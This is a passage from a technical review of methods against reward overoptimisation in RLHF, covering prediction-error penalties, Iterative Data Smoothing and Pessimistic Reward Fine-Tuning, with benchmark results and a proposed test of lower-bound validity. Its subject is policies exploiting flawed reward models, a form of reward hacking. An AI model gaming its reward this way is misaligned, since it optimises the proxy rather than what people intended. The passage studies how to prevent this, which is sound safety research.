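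The method's accuracy depends on what the second network is trained to predict. On GSM8K at $N=512$, accuracy was 81.0% when the original method predicted the reward model's features and 74.9% when the target was a network with random weights, at the same penalty weight. The theorem, however, assumes a target with random weights, although its inputs are already features from a language model.

A more accurate predictor didn't give a better penalty either. Two larger predictors had about half the error of the smaller ones, but at the largest $N$ the answers selected with them were correct 78.4% and 80.2% of the time, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the smaller predictors. Yu and colleagues suggest that the larger networks also predict unfamiliar responses too well. The prediction error therefore depends partly on the predictor network, so we can't read it as an error bar for the reward.

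### Training the reward to be pessimistic

Zhu and colleagues' *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) changes the reward without measuring uncertainty. It gradually replaces the annotators' yes-or-no labels with the reward model's predicted probabilities. With these softer labels, C's estimated lead stays finite even if C won all four of its comparisons. This reduces some extreme rewards but does not correct the rewards of responses that nobody compared.

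Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, instead search for a reward that fits the comparisons but gives a low value to the policy that would exploit it. Their method, Pessimistic Reward Fine-Tuning (PET), minimises

$$\frac1n\mathcal L(r)+\mu\,\max_\pi\big\{\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[r]\big\},$$

where $\mu$ is 0.1 in the experiments and the maximum is over best-of-$n'$ policies that sample from a fine-tuned model. This resembles the offline version of VPO, but has no KL penalty.

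Normally the learner would have to retrain the policy after every change in the reward. Best-of-$n'$ sampling avoids this, because taking the response with the highest $r$ gives the highest average $r$ of any way to pick from the same $n'$ responses. At each step, PET draws 64 responses to a prompt and lowers the reward of the highest-scoring one relative to that of a response from the reference policy. The first term limits how far the reward can move from the labels.

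With a linear reward, the penalty is roughly proportional to the squared width, as it is for VPO. It lowers the estimated value of a policy with relative average features $\psi$ by about $\tfrac{\mu n}2\|\psi\|_{H^{-1}}^2$. In well-covered directions $H$ grows in proportion to $n$, so for a fixed $\mu$ the penalty doesn't shrink with more labels. Xu and colleagues avoid this in their theorem by letting $\mu$ fall like $1/\sqrt n$. With a neural network, gradient descent may also find a moderately pessimistic reward near its starting point and miss much lower ones that fit the data equally well.

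They tested PET on summaries of Reddit posts, using 1-billion-parameter Pythia models for both the policy and the reward. Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct judged each summary against a human-written one. The table shows the results after training with PPO.

| Reward | KL penalty in PPO | Win rate against human summaries | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Standard | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
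| PET | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| PET | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, the standard reward led to a useless policy, while the PET reward led to one of the best in the experiment. Xu and colleagues conclude that a pessimistic reward makes the KL penalty unnecessary, and the result supports them for this model and amount of training. The result also shows that a policy with a large KL divergence isn't necessarily bad.

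The evidence that PET is better than an ordinary KL penalty is weaker. Over two random seeds, the average win rates were 41.4% for PET and 40.5% for standard PPO, with standard errors of 0.6 and 0.3. When the judge compared the two methods' summaries directly, PET won 57.2% of the time. But Xu and colleagues report only one weight for the KL penalty, and a better-tuned weight might have closed this gap. PET nearly tied with DPO, winning 51.2% of the time with a standard error of 1.2.

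The theorem doesn't cover the PPO policy in the last row, because it applies only to best-of-$n'$ policies. With $n'=64$, the KL divergence of those policies from the model they sample from is at most about 3.2. The PPO policy reached 114, so it must have produced many responses unlike those that PET had used to lower the reward. It still did well, which is encouraging, but this result comes from only one task.

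PET also improved best-of-$n'$ sampling, though perhaps not by preventing overoptimisation. With 16 samples, the win rate was 38.2% with PET and 28.4% with the standard reward. With 128 samples, it was 36.8% and 34.2%. The standard reward's win rate was still rising at 128 samples, so PET had no decline to prevent. If PET mainly stopped exploitation, its lead should grow with the number of samples, but it was largest with the fewest samples. PET may instead have made the reward better at ranking ordinary summaries.

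A second task was to continue IMDB film reviews in a positive tone. One classifier both labelled the comparisons and scored the trained policies, so the true reward was known. PET scored 98.3 in the main experiment, compared with 95.0 for DPO and 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty. PET averaged 96.1 over two seeds, which implies that the other run scored about 93.9, below DPO.

Xu and colleagues also ran their own implementation of Huang and colleagues' χPO. Over two seeds, it averaged 38.2% on summaries and 93.0 on film reviews, compared with 37.5% and 95.0 for DPO. χPO has a stronger guarantee than DPO, but it showed no clear advantage on either task.

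### Does the penalised reward stay below the true reward?

The guarantee for pessimism requires the penalised reward to be a lower bound on the true reward, but none of the three recent papers measures how often it is. They measure whether the final responses improve, which can happen even if the bound is wrong. For example, a penalty may improve responses simply by favouring well-formatted answers or keeping the policy close to familiar text.

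Yu and colleagues couldn't check the bound directly because they rescaled both the reward and the penalty to a standard deviation of 1, while the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Xu and colleagues came closer to being able to check it with film reviews, where the true reward was known, but they reported only the policies' scores.

A gold model like the one Gao and colleagues used would allow a proper test. If the preference labels are generated from its rewards with the Bradley-Terry formula, the true reward differences are known on the same scale as the estimates. One could then train a policy with the penalty and count how often the penalised reward difference exceeds the true one.

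A check of how often the lower bounds are correct has to use the trained policy's own responses. Suppose there are 100 equally good responses with equally wide, independent intervals, and each lower bound has a 95% chance of being correct, meaning that it doesn't exceed the true reward. A check on randomly chosen responses would find the bound correct 95% of the time. But if any of the 100 bounds is too high, a policy that picks the response with the highest lower bound will pick one whose bound is too high. This happens more than 99% of the time.
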